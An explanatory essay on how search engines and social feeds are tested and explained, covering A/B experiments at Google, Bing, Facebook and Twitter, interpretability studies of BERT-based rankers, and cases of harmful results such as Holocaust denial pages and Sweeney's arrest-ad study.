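The usual way to measure the effect of a change is a randomised comparison, or A/B test. The software assigns users at random to one of two groups. The control group keeps the current version of the engine, and the other group gets the changed version. Each user sees the same version on every visit. Since only chance decides who gets which version, the two groups should be alike in every other way. If they behave differently, the cause is either the change or luck.

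Luck matters less in larger groups. Suppose 40.0% of the control group and 40.6% of the other group come back the next day. With 1,000 users in each group, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about two percentage points, so a gap of 0.6 points is very weak evidence of a real difference. With 100,000 in each, the typical gap from luck is about 0.2 points, so a gap of 0.6 is probably real. Microsoft checks its testing system by giving both groups the same version, as Kohavi, Deng and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012). If the system is working properly, it should report a difference in only about one in twenty of these tests.

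Google usually starts a live test with 0.1% of users. It compares many measures, including what people click on, how long they take to click and how often they abandon a search. *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists Google's latest published yearly counts, which are for 2023. That year Google ran 719,326 quality tests with its raters and 124,942 side-by-side experiments, in which raters compared the results with and without a change. It also ran 16,871 live experiments and launched 4,781 changes.

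That is one launch for every three and a half live experiments. Search Engine Roundtable reported 1,653 launches and 9,800 live experiments for an earlier year, or about one in six. These ratios are only a rough measure of how often Google's engineers predict wrongly. One launch may follow several live experiments as engineers adjust a change and retest it. The launches include new features and changes to the look of the page as well as changes to ranking. Reviewers can reject a change over legal or privacy concerns even if it worked as predicted. An engineer may also test an idea that she thinks will probably fail, in which case its failure confirms her prediction.

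### Most ideas don't work

A better test of foresight is whether each idea improved the measure its designers wanted to improve. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft did, although teams build features because they believe they are useful.

Bing's success rate was lower than that of Microsoft as a whole. A passage quoted in *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* (2017) gives it as about 10–20%, "in line with other search engines", and Kohavi (2022) gives it as 15%. The Bing and Microsoft figures may not be comparable, though. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) warn that companies count successes in different ways. They also define success as an improvement in a company's overall measure, which is probably harder to move than the measure most directly affected by the change. Bing's engineers had also probably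 made the easiest improvements already.

Some ideas that appear to succeed in tests do so by chance. Suppose 150 of 1,000 ideas work and the other 850 do nothing. A typical test would detect 80% of the ideas that work, or 120. It would also show an improvement for about 2.5% of the ideas that do nothing, or 21. So 21 of the 141 apparent successes, or 15%, would be false, and the company might launch them.

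Makers may be able to predict how good their engine will be overall, but Bing's engineers were usually wrong about whether their next change would improve it. Their experiments also quite commonly raised or lowered revenue by 1% without anyone intending it (Bing, 2013).

### A bug that raised revenue

A bug in one of Bing's experiments gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of the executives' main long-term goals were to increase Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a great success.

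Kohavi and colleagues explain that when the search results got worse, users who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, which raised the number of queries. Users also clicked on advertisements more, because the advertisements were no worse than before and now looked better next to the other results. Such a change may bring in more money for a while, until users switch to another search engine.

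To find a better measure, the researchers split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If a bug forces them to make 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22,000. If they later get frustrated and have only 8 sessions a month, it falls to 17,600. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure, reasoning that satisfied users return more often.

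Google's leaders also understood the general lesson that Bing's engineers learned from this bug. In a 2019 email quoted in Near Media's *Is Google's engagement-hacking masking stalled growth?*, Ben Gomes, who then ran search at Google, wrote that the company could easily increase queries in the short term in ways that were bad for users, such as turning off spelling correction. He could predict that effect without running a test.

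A measure can also rise when people's behaviour hasn't changed. In another Microsoft experiment, engineers added code that slightly delayed the opening of a result, and the system recorded more clicks, although delays usually put people off. The delay gave browsers more time to report each click before moving to the next page, so fewer reports went missing.

### Do people search less when results get worse?

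Pandu Nayak testified in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google's search team had long believed "almost as an article of faith" that raising the rater score made search more helpful. To check this, the company studied whether people searched more when the score went up and less when it went down. The study included a drop of one point, twice the drop Nayak thought removing Wikipedia would cause. Nayak said usage did change with the score, though the size of the effect is secret. He found this remarkable because users don't know Google has changed anything.

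The relationship looked like a straight line, so a drop of one point had about twice the effect of a drop of half a point. But the data scientists warned they had tested only a limited range of changes. If Google made its results much worse, it might lose far more traffic than the straight line implied. So even after measuring an effect, the company could be confident only about changes of roughly the size it had tested.

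Bing's bug seems to show the opposite, since worse results led to more queries. Ryan Moulton, who set up the Google experiments, offered an explanation that fits both findings in posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in 2025. He said that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse, and that short-term and long-term measures of usage can move in opposite directions. A frustrated user may make extra queries today but look up fewer things next month.

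The judge in the antitrust case drew a different conclusion from Google's research. According to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*, he noted an internal study that found Google could make search worse without losing revenue. Moulton complained that the judge had mistaken large effects for small ones, but also said he himself never learned the effect on advertising revenue. Usage could fall while revenue held up, especially if the lost searches earned little.

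Google removed news results for 1% of users in eight EU countries for two and a half months. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) reports that the number of daily users fell by 0.8%, but search advertising revenue did not change. Anyone who had looked only at revenue would have concluded that removing the news made no difference. However, Google had an interest in showing that news earns it little, because European law gives publishers rights over how it uses their articles.

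### Facebook's meaningful interactions

Outsiders know more about some social media feeds than about search, partly because of leaked documents. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful interactions" between people, such as a friend's request for advice. Mosseri (2018) warned publishers in *Bringing People Closer Together* that many of them would reach fewer readers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it.

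To measure success, the company gave each kind of reaction a number of points. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people were connected. Before these multipliers were applied, a holiday photo with 200 likes and 2 significant comments would earn 260 points, and a provocative article with 20 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 620.

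Several of Facebook's predictions came true. People spent less time on the site, and many publishers lost traffic. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had also slowed a long decline in comments, a goal the company had talked about less in public.

But Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. A team of data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

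The political parties had a reason to blame Facebook for their own nastiness. BuzzFeed, a publisher that complained about the change, also had a reason to blame Facebook, because it had lost traffic. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The company's experiments are better evidence than these claims. In tests, less false content spread when Facebook put less weight on how likely people were to share or comment on a post further down a chain of reshares. Facebook made this adjustment for posts about civic matters and health in spring 2020.

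An ordinary randomised test would probably have missed much of the harm. If Facebook had given the new ranking to 1% of users, a Polish party would have had little reason to rewrite its posts for them. The party changed its behaviour because the ranking applied to almost everyone, and this affected what every user saw, including any control group. James Barnes, a former employee, said Facebook had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

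### An effect Twitter could measure but not explain

When Twitter introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this control group with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked feed, to measure how the ranking affected politics. According to The Conversation, the control group had about 11.6 million accounts and the other group had 46.5 million.

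The researchers looked at posts by legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2020. They calculated how much the ranking increased each party's reach:

amplification = (share of ranked group who saw a post) ÷ (share of control group who saw one) − 1

A party's amplification would be 100% if 10% of the control group and 20% of the ranked group saw at least one of its posts. In every country except Germany, the main party of the right was amplified significantly more than the main party of the left.

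| Country | Main party of the left | Amplification | Main party of the right | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals | 43% | Conservatives | 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour | 112% | Conservatives | 176% |

However, the researchers found no link between a politician's party and how much the ranking amplified that politician individually. Both findings can be true because a party's reach depends on how far its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 10 people in the old feed, with no overlap, so their party reaches 20. In the ranked feed, each politician reaches 20 people. The party then reaches 40 people if the two audiences don't overlap, but still only 20 if they are the same. A feed could therefore amplify one party more than another even if it amplified every politician equally.

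These figures probably understate the effect, because people in the control group saw posts shared by users with the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, and the result is more credible because it was awkward for the company. They could not say what caused the effect. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, but left the mechanism to future research. Twitter said the reason was much harder to establish, because the pattern came from both the system and the people using it.

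A later experiment on the same network, now called X, suggests that companies can also miss a ranked feed's influence if they test it only by turning it off for some users. In 2023 Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one, according to Bocconi University. Switching the ranked feed on made users' political attitudes more conservative, but switching it off did not reverse the change. They found that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. X has since rewritten its ranking, so the result may not apply to its current feed.

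### Does keeping a tested change mean choosing its effects?

All this suggests that engineers often fail to foresee what their changes will do. But one could reply that their foresight hardly matters, because they test their changes. Reviewers at Google see the measured effects before they approve a launch. If they approve it, they choose those effects knowingly, much as the employer who has read the applications chooses Jones.

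An unforeseen effect can become intended if testing reveals it and the designers keep the change because of it. If reviewers launch a change because it raised the rater score, they intend the higher score, even if the engineer had expected the change to do something else. Likewise, if Bing had kept its bug in order to earn 30% more per user, the extra revenue would have been intended.

The reply shows only that the company knew about side effects. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed extending Facebook's fix for reshares beyond civic and health posts. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it significantly reduced the interactions the company was trying to promote. Hagey and Horwitz's evidence doesn't suggest that he wanted people to be angry. He was more like the man who keeps pumping poisoned water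 for his wages. The company may not have foreseen in January 2018 that its change would reward outrage, but it knew by 2020, so keeping that part of the ranking was a different kind of decision from introducing it.

The reply fails for effects that nobody measured. Twitter improved its ranked feed over several years using the differences between its two groups, so its engineers were choosing between versions based on test results. If those results didn't include each party's reach, the engineers could not have known that they were also choosing how much to amplify the Canadian Conservatives. The data needed to find this out already existed, but somebody had to think to check.

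Testing changes one at a time can also miss how they interact. Gary Illyes of Google said in 2024 that the company very often has to roll back experiments because two of them "might interact very badly with each other", according to Search Engine Roundtable. If each of the 16,871 live experiments in 2023 had lasted two weeks, about 650 would have been running at once. That makes more than 200,000 possible pairs, too many to check individually.

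Rare results are an even bigger problem for the reply. Google handles roughly 190 billion searches in two weeks, so a live test on 0.1% of users would cover about 190 million of them. Suppose people worldwide search for a certain person's name 100 times in those two weeks. On average, only 0.1 of those searches would fall in the test, so there is about a 90% chance that the test would include none of them. If it did include one, and the result was terrible, that one search would not visibly change an average over 190 million.

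The raters are no more likely to catch it. The name probably isn't in their sample. Even if it were, and its score fell from 80 to 0, the average over 15,000 queries would drop by about 0.005 points, assuming every query counts equally. In the test that retrained six components on less data, the margin of error was more than twenty times as large as that drop. Google (2008) acknowledged that it can "never measure anything close to all the queries" it will get.

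Google did choose to judge changes by averages, knowing that a better average can hide some very bad results. But the reviewers can't have weighed the damage to this particular person against the benefits to everyone else, because they saw nothing about her. They would find out only if somebody reported the result or an engineer happened to search for her name.

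## Can the makers explain a result after it has appeared?

Suppose somebody reports the result for that woman's name, and an engineer looks at it the next morning. The engineer already has the query and the results, so she has to explain why this page came first rather than predict which page would.

People can often explain something they couldn't have predicted, as when an investigator finds the cause of a crash. They can also often predict something without being able to explain it, as when a commuter knows that the 8:15 will be late but not why. An engineer needs the explanation mainly because it tells her what to fix. Pandu Nayak described Google's work on ranking similarly in his 2025 call. According to the U.S. Department of Justice notes, Google finds a problem, investigates what its signals are missing, and then looks for a way to supply it.

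One of Nayak's examples was the query "did the Holocaust occur", for which Google had reportedly put a Holocaust denier's page at the top. A plausible explanation is that deniers write about whether the Holocaust occurred far more often than historians do, so their pages matched the wording of the query more closely. If so, removing the page would only have let another denier's page take its place. Google instead changed its ranking to put reliable pages first.

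### Who finds the engine opaque?

People call search engines opaque for several reasons, some of which don't apply to the engines' makers. Jenna Burrell distinguishes three in *How the machine thinks* (2016). A company may keep its methods secret, or people may lack the technical training to understand them. The third reason is that machine learning can produce a calculation that even a trained person with full access can't follow. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between the way these systems optimise huge numbers of quantities at once and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

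Secrecy mostly affects outsiders. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim said in a 2025 call that leaked documents had named some parts of Google's ranking but not the curves and thresholds, according to U.S. Department of Justice notes. A website owner who read the documents still couldn't have explained why her page had dropped. Google's engineers can look up the curves and thresholds or ask a colleague who knows them. Lack of technical training is a problem for judges and journalists, and perhaps for some of Google's managers, but not for the engineers. Even the engineers, however, have trouble explaining results that come from machine learning, and no colleague can solve that problem for them.

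Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a system or to the situation of the people dealing with it. Opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training clearly belongs to people's situation, since the same engine can be opaque to a publisher and clear to an engineer. The opacity of a neural network is closer to a property of the system, although better tools might reduce it.

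The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what skilled makers can and can't know. She separates three kinds of knowledge:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program follows. In the toy engine, the engineer knows that it multiplies topicality, quality and clicks.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. She knows which lines do the multiplying, and would notice if one of them read the quality figure from the wrong column.
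- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. She knows that page A's numbers were 8, 2 and 3 when the user typed the query.

An engineer may understand the formula and the code perfectly but be unable to explain a result from Tuesday, because nobody kept a copy of the page as it was that day. The result may also have depended on a live experiment the user was in, or on the user's city.

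Creel points out that a learned component involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Google's engineers know how they trained DeepRank, but they can't state the rule it now uses to score pages.

Hand-written code can become opaque too. Creel discusses *kludges*, which are local fixes that programmers add because they work, not for any principled reason. Climate models accumulate them as scientists join separate models of clouds, ice and oceans. After enough of them, the program no longer follows the tidy algorithm its makers would describe. Something similar could happen to Google's hand-crafted signals, since each adjustment for an unusual case could make the next failure a little harder to trace.

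Speed doesn't prevent anyone from explaining a result afterwards. Creel notes that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast for a person to follow, but that people can understand it as soon as it is over. An engineer has no time to trace a ranking before the user sees it, but can spend a week tracing it later.

### Is a good track record enough?

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* (2019) that people can gain knowledge from a computer simulation even if nobody can check its steps. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people, for example, trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. The grounds for trusting a simulation include tests of the program, its past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

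Google could similarly point to its raters, live experiments and long record of use as grounds for trusting its search engine. That is probably enough for someone who only wants a useful page, but it is a poor answer to the woman whose name brought up a damaging page. Even if the engine does well on 98% of queries, she wants to know whether hers is among the other 2% and, if so, why.

An engineer repairing the search engine also needs more than a track record, which can show that something has gone wrong but not which part to change. Creel argues that transparency helps makers detect results they neither expected nor wanted, especially when they have no other way to check a computation. Search engineers need transparency less for detecting bad results than climate scientists do, because anyone can open a page and see that it is bad. They need it more for finding out what caused the bad result.

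People affected by a decision may also refuse to rely on a process that gives no reasons. Creel cites research in which doctors distrusted unexplained diagnoses and so did not use systems that had been shown to reduce errors. Most search users probably seldom ask for reasons, as a search company could point out, but those who do tend to be people whom a result has hurt.

### Google's debugging tool

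Google's engineers can get much of the explanation from an internal tool. In Nayak's search for James Allan, the professor on the call, the tool first showed the rewritten query, which alone can explain a bad result. If the software had put too much weight on "Allen" as a spelling of "Allan", another professor's page might have come first.

The tool also showed a table of the ten web results, with a score for each top-level signal and a total called "Final IR". Nayak could select any two results and compare them signal by signal. In the toy engine, the comparison of pages A and B would look like this, using the logarithm of each signal:

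| Signal | Page A | Page B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topicality | 2.08 | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| Quality | 0.69 | 1.39 | −0.69 |
| Clicks | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Total | 3.87 | 3.69 | 0.18 |

Because each total is a sum, A's leads on the three signals add up to its overall lead, apart from rounding. Its leads on topicality and clicks are each larger than its overall lead of 0.18, so B would have come first if A had lost either one.

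Such a table is easier to read because each of Google's signals always works in one direction. If A has more clicks than B, the engineer knows that the extra clicks helped A. If clicks instead raised the score up to some value and lowered it after that, she would have to find out where each page was on the curve before she could say what a few more clicks would do.

The tool gives engineers a good deal of run transparency. If they built the top-level signal by hand, they can look at the raw signals behind it. But they may eventually reach a number that came from a neural network, which the table can't break down any further.

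### Explaining a learned signal

Suppose the engineer finds that the damaging page came first because DeepRank scored it 0.9 and the next page 0.2. She knows which signal was responsible, but not what about the page produced the 0.9.

She can learn something by changing the page. If she deletes one sentence from a copy and the score drops to 0.3, that sentence mattered. General tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses *explainability* for what such tools offer, which concerns why a system produced an output, and *interpretability* for understanding how the system works inside.

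Deleting sentences can mislead her. If either of two sentences on the page would be enough for a high score, deleting one at a time leaves the score high, and neither seems to matter. Even if she finds the right sentence, she may not know how a similar sentence will affect another page's score.

She might learn more from Google's eDeepRank, which is meant to split such a signal into more transparent components. In an invented example, the 0.9 might consist of 0.5 for matching words, 0.3 for matching meanings and 0.1 that fits neither. The debugging table would then have three rows for DeepRank instead of one, so she could see whether matching words or matching meanings had put the page first.

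How much this explains depends on where the components come from. If DeepRank computes them separately and adds them up, the three rows describe how it works. But if Google finds the components afterwards, by looking for familiar signals that add up to roughly the right total, they only summarize how the model usually behaves. Such a summary is most likely to fail on strange pages, which are the ones people complain about. Kim's brief description of eDeepRank fits either possibility.

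### How to test one part of a neural ranker

Researchers outside Google can't inspect DeepRank, but they have studied the internals of smaller models of the same family, most of them based on BERT. These models divide a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates the lists.

Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which copy information between tokens. Each head computes how much information each token receives from each of the others. In Nayak's example about the animal that didn't cross the road, a head might copy information from "animal" to "it". The text begins with a special marker, which collects information from the rest of the text. The models in these studies compute their relevance scores from the marker's final list of numbers.

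To find out which heads matter, researchers use *activation patching*, which means replacing the output of one part of the running model (an activation) with its output from a different run. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) adapts the method to search. One of the paper's examples uses the query "average snowfall nyc" and a short page giving New York's average snowfall as 75 cm a year.

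They make two copies of the page. At the end of one they add the word "snowfall", and at the end of the other they add "a", which keeps the two copies the same length. The copy with the extra "snowfall" should score higher, because it contains the query word twice. The test then has four steps, shown here with invented scores:

1. Run the model on the copy with "a" and record its score, which is 10.
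2. Run the model on the copy with "snowfall", record its score, which is 12, and save the output of every head.
3. Run the model on the copy with "a" again, but replace the output of one head with the output saved in step 2. The later layers carry on from there, and the score is now 11.
4. Calculate how much of the original gap the replacement restored:

effect = (11 − 10) ÷ (12 − 10) = 0.5

An effect of 0 means that replacing this head made no difference, and an effect of 1 means that it closed the whole gap. The researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 for each head, over many queries and pages.

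In *probing*, an older method, researchers train a small program to read a fact, such as how often a word occurs, from the model's internal numbers. If the program succeeds, the numbers contain that fact, but the model may not be using it. Patching gives better evidence of use, because researchers change the model's calculation and measure the effect on the score.

### Heads that respond to repeated words

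Chen and colleagues tested a model called TAS-B, which has 72 heads, 12 in each of its 6 layers. Like Google's RankEmbed, it computes embeddings for queries and pages separately. The texts came from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages that researchers often use to train and test rankers. From about 6,800 queries, Chen and colleagues selected the 100 whose scores changed most when they added a query word, with 100 pages for each.

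Four of the 72 heads stood out. Replacing their outputs restored more than the whole gap, and disabling them made the model perform significantly worse. The earliest two mainly connected the added word to its other occurrences, so they may be doing something like counting. All four strongly affected the most relevant tenth of the pages for each query but barely affected the least relevant tenth, so they seem to strengthen a match that the model has already found.

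The researchers chose the queries that responded most, which made the effects easier to see, but the effects may be weaker for ordinary queries. The study also tested only one model. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) reproduced most of the key experiments and found some of the same mechanisms with Spanish and Chinese texts.

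A second reproduction, *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025), reports that the original paper describes the test correctly but that its code put the filler word in the wrong place. With the filler in the right place, three heads stood out instead of four. When van Marken and Petcu added the query word at the beginning of the page instead of the end, those three heads had a negative effect. "These heads count words" is therefore at best a rough description of what they do.

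The two researchers also kept adding the same word to a document. A standard principle in search is that each further occurrence of a query word should raise the document's score, but by less than the one before. At first, one more occurrence lowered the score in about 8% of cases, and by about the tenth addition it did so in 39%. The researchers excluded these cases and found that some heads followed the expected pattern of diminishing returns for roughly the first five additions. This finding therefore applies only to cases where adding the word did not lower the score.

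Here TAS-B clearly differs from Google's hand-built signals, although a page that ends with the same word ten times is unusual, and models often behave oddly on texts unlike those they learned from. An engineer who sees that a page repeats a query word can't assume that the repetition raised its TAS-B score. She would have to run the model on the page without the repetition to find out.

### A model that relearned an old formula

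TAS-B processes a query and a page separately, so it never compares them word by word. A *cross-encoder* processes the two together, which is slower but usually more accurate, so engines use it to reorder a short list of pages. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) analyzed the internal workings of MiniLM, a small 12-layer cross-encoder. They used path patching, an extension of activation patching that also traces where a head's information goes.

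The model had learned something similar to BM25, an old formula for scoring pages by the words they contain. Thirteen heads match words in the query with the same or similar words on the page, so "Toronto" can count slightly when the query contains "Quebec". The outputs of these heads also reflect how often a word is repeated and how long the page is. The table of numbers that the model starts from contains information about how rare each word is. Four heads near the end of the model then appear to combine all this into a score.

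The researchers tested the part of the explanation about rare words by editing the model. They took a query such as "computer science department number" and a page containing only the word "computer". The page's score mostly went up when they changed the model's numbers so that "computer" counted as rarer, and mostly went down when they made it count as more common. This is better evidence than a description of the heads alone, because the edits had the effects expected from the explanation.

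They then wrote a simple formula based on this explanation and fitted it to the model's scores. Across 12 datasets, the median correlation between the formula and the model was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25. A correlation of 0.84 means the formula accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores (0.84 × 0.84). Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from parts of the model they didn't study, effects that a simple sum can't capture, or world knowledge the model picked up in training.

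The missing 29% matters a lot when an engineer wants to explain one list of results, because two pages near the top often have similar scores, and whatever the formula leaves out can easily decide which comes first. The researchers also compared how well the formula and the model ranked pages. On a standard measure, the model's median was 0.50, the formula's was 0.43, and a formula fitted to random inputs got 0.36, so the formula recovered only about half of the model's advantage over the random-input formula. If eDeepRank summarises DeepRank in a similar way, it probably has the same weakness.

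### Do similar models work in the same way?

*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, late 2026) is the broadest study so far. It compares MiniLM with two versions of another cross-encoder, MonoBERT. The models range from 33 million to 340 million parameters but rank pages about equally well. The researchers tested them on 226 queries whose results human assessors had judged, and on six collections from outside the models' training, including ones on finance and Covid.

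Because patching would have taken too much computation with so many models and datasets, the researchers used quicker methods, such as estimating each head's contribution to the score and blocking the flow of information between parts of the text. Eight of the ten heads that contributed most in MiniLM were among the thirteen that Lu and colleagues had found by patching. Since the two teams used different methods, this overlap is good evidence that those heads match words.

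All three models matched identical words in the early and middle layers and related meanings later on, then gathered the evidence for a final score. MiniLM mostly refined the information within the query's tokens before passing it to the marker at the start of the text, whereas the larger MonoBERT passed on less refined information and refined it at the marker. Both MonoBERT models also relied on partly different heads when the subject was unfamiliar, while MiniLM used a more consistent set.

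MiniLM may even work by detecting when a page is irrelevant, and give a high score when it detects no irrelevance. In one test, the researchers blocked all attention except the marker's attention to itself, which they gradually increased from 0 to 1. MiniLM's relevance estimate rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.92, although the page was unrelated to the query. Neither MonoBERT model showed such a steady rise. The researchers also found heads in MiniLM that were more active when a page was irrelevant.

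That test used a single query and page, and the researchers suspect that information leaked past the blocks in a related test, so the idea needs more testing. If it is right, the obvious explanation of many results would be misleading. An engineer might say that a page came first because it matched the query, when it came first because nothing on it activated the heads that detect a mismatch. Lu and colleagues had described the same model, MiniLM, as adding up matches. It could be doing both, but an engineer might repair it differently depending on which explanation they used.

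### Building a ranker that explains itself

Engineers could build a model that is easier to explain, instead of taking a finished one apart. *IMRNNs* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2026) adds two small neural networks to an existing embedding model, which stays unchanged. One network moves the pages' embeddings to suit the query, and the other moves the query's embedding to suit the collection of pages. The researchers can calculate exactly how far and in what direction each embedding has moved. They then look for words whose embeddings lie in that direction and offer these as the explanation.

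One of their examples is the query "What currency is used in Mexico?" The added networks reduced the similarity score of a page about the peso from 0.94 to 0.87 and that of an irrelevant page about weather forecasts from 0.39 to 0.05, which widened the gap between them. The words for the peso page included "peso" and "Mexico", and those for the weather page included "raining" and "sky". On seven datasets, the method improved three measures of retrieval quality by an average of 6% to 7% over competing methods, so a system that is easier to explain doesn't have to be worse.

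But the words explain only the movement, not the score of 0.94 that the peso page had before the new networks did anything. That score came from an ordinary embedding model that nobody has explained. Some of the words are also noise, such as "airport" in the list for the peso page and "ridges" in the list for the query. Someone who knows that the page is about the peso can pick out the right word, but an engineer investigating a strange result may not be able to tell which words to ignore. Saxena and colleagues judged the explanations on selected examples, which doesn't show how often the words would mislead an engineer.

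The method would also be hard to use at Google's scale. The work for each query grows with the number of pages, and the researchers expect difficulties above ten million pages. Google's index is at least ten thousand times that size.

### From small models to Google's

Some researchers hope to apply findings from small models to large ones. This assumes that similar mechanisms appear in different models, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call the *universality hypothesis*. The hypothesis remains unproven, but the studies of rankers support it for word matching, which researchers have found in TAS-B, MiniLM and both versions of MonoBERT. DeepRank is also based on BERT, so it very probably has word-matching heads.

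The hypothesis holds less well for how a model turns matches into a score, since three closely related models did this in different ways. Nobody could work out from these studies how DeepRank does it. The studies are even less informative about larger models such as MUM, or about anything Google has added since.

Google's engineers can run the same tests on their own models, using the query and page that somebody complained about, so they don't need to rely on small models. Testing all 72 heads of TAS-B on one pair of pages takes only 72 extra runs. A large model has many more heads, but Google could test them all for a single complaint, though not for two billion new queries a day.

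Deciding what to test would be harder. Chen and colleagues knew they were looking for the effect of a repeated word, so they could make two pages that differed only in that word. An engineer who wants to know why an old court report came first for a woman's name has to guess the reason before making the second page. It might be the surname in the headline, the formal style or the name of the town. If the engineer guesses wrong, she has ruled out one cause and has to start again. Language models could now suggest and test hundreds of guesses overnight, but she would still have to judge whether the one that worked was the real reason or only part of it.

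## Who is responsible for a result that nobody intended?

Even if the engineer works out why the old court report came first, the woman it names may want somebody to take responsibility for the harm. The company can often truthfully reply that nobody there chose the result. Google has given this kind of reply since at least 2004.

### An antisemitic site at the top

In March 2004, people who searched Google for "Jew" found an antisemitic site called Jew Watch ranked first among more than 1.72 million pages, according to the Jewish Journal's *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004). A Google representative said that algorithms alone determined the results and that the company was "not able to make any manual changes", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004).

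Google then added a notice above the results with a link to a longer statement. In a version of that statement from three years later, *An explanation of our search results* (2007), Google apologised for the upsetting experience and explained that antisemitic writers often use the word "Jew", while Jewish organisations are more likely to write "Jewish". Before the controversy, only about one query in ten million had contained the word. Google described the result as one of the anomalies "that cannot be predicted", and said that petitions could not influence its automated ranking. According to Fortune (2016), Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who is Jewish, was aghast at the results but thought that imposing his own view on them would be "a bad technology practice".

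People outside Google changed the result. *The Google Dilemma* (Grimmelmann, 2008) describes how a Jewish activist asked people to link the word to a Wikipedia article. Neo-Nazi sites responded with links of their own, but the Wikipedia article eventually ranked higher.

Google said that it omitted sites when the law required it or when they maliciously tried to manipulate the results. It could therefore have changed this result manually, but had decided not to.

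### "Did the Holocaust happen?"

In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr wrote in the *Guardian* that when she typed "did the hol", Google suggested the question "Did the Holocaust happen?" The top result was a Holocaust denial page on Stormfront, a white supremacist site. History News Network's *Columnist discovers that Holocaust deniers have tricked Google algorithm* reprints part of her article.

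Google first told the BBC that search was "a reflection of the content that exists on the web" and that showing hate sites did not mean endorsing them, according to International Business Times' *Google Rethinking Search Queries After 'Did Holocaust Happen' Results Feature Denial Sites*. It had said much the same in 2004, but this time it also changed the ranking. On 20 December a spokesperson told Fortune that "we don't always get it right" and that Google had improved its algorithm to bring up more credible pages.

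The change worked unevenly. Search Engine Land's *Official* found that, on an iPad, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum ranked first and Stormfront second. A few days later, Search Engine Land's *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged* reported that Stormfront had disappeared from the first page. But on 10 January, Mic's *Did the Holocaust happen?* found denial sites back on top, both for that question and for "is the Holocaust real". Google later told its raters to flag Holocaust denial, according to a headline on Slashdot.

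### Advertisements that suggested an arrest

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, and its database contained no arrest record for her.

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether such advertisements appeared more often for some names than for others. She collected 2,184 full names of real people. Their first names came mostly from earlier studies of birth records, which had identified names given mainly to black babies or mainly to white babies. In autumn 2012, she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the Reuters news site, where Google supplied the advertisements.

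| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Mainly black | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| | Mainly white | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google | Mainly black | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| | Mainly white | 66 | 53 | 80% |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on Reuters in fewer than one in a thousand studies. These figures add up to 599 arrest advertisements on Reuters. Elsewhere the paper gives the total as 544, but her statistical test matches 599.

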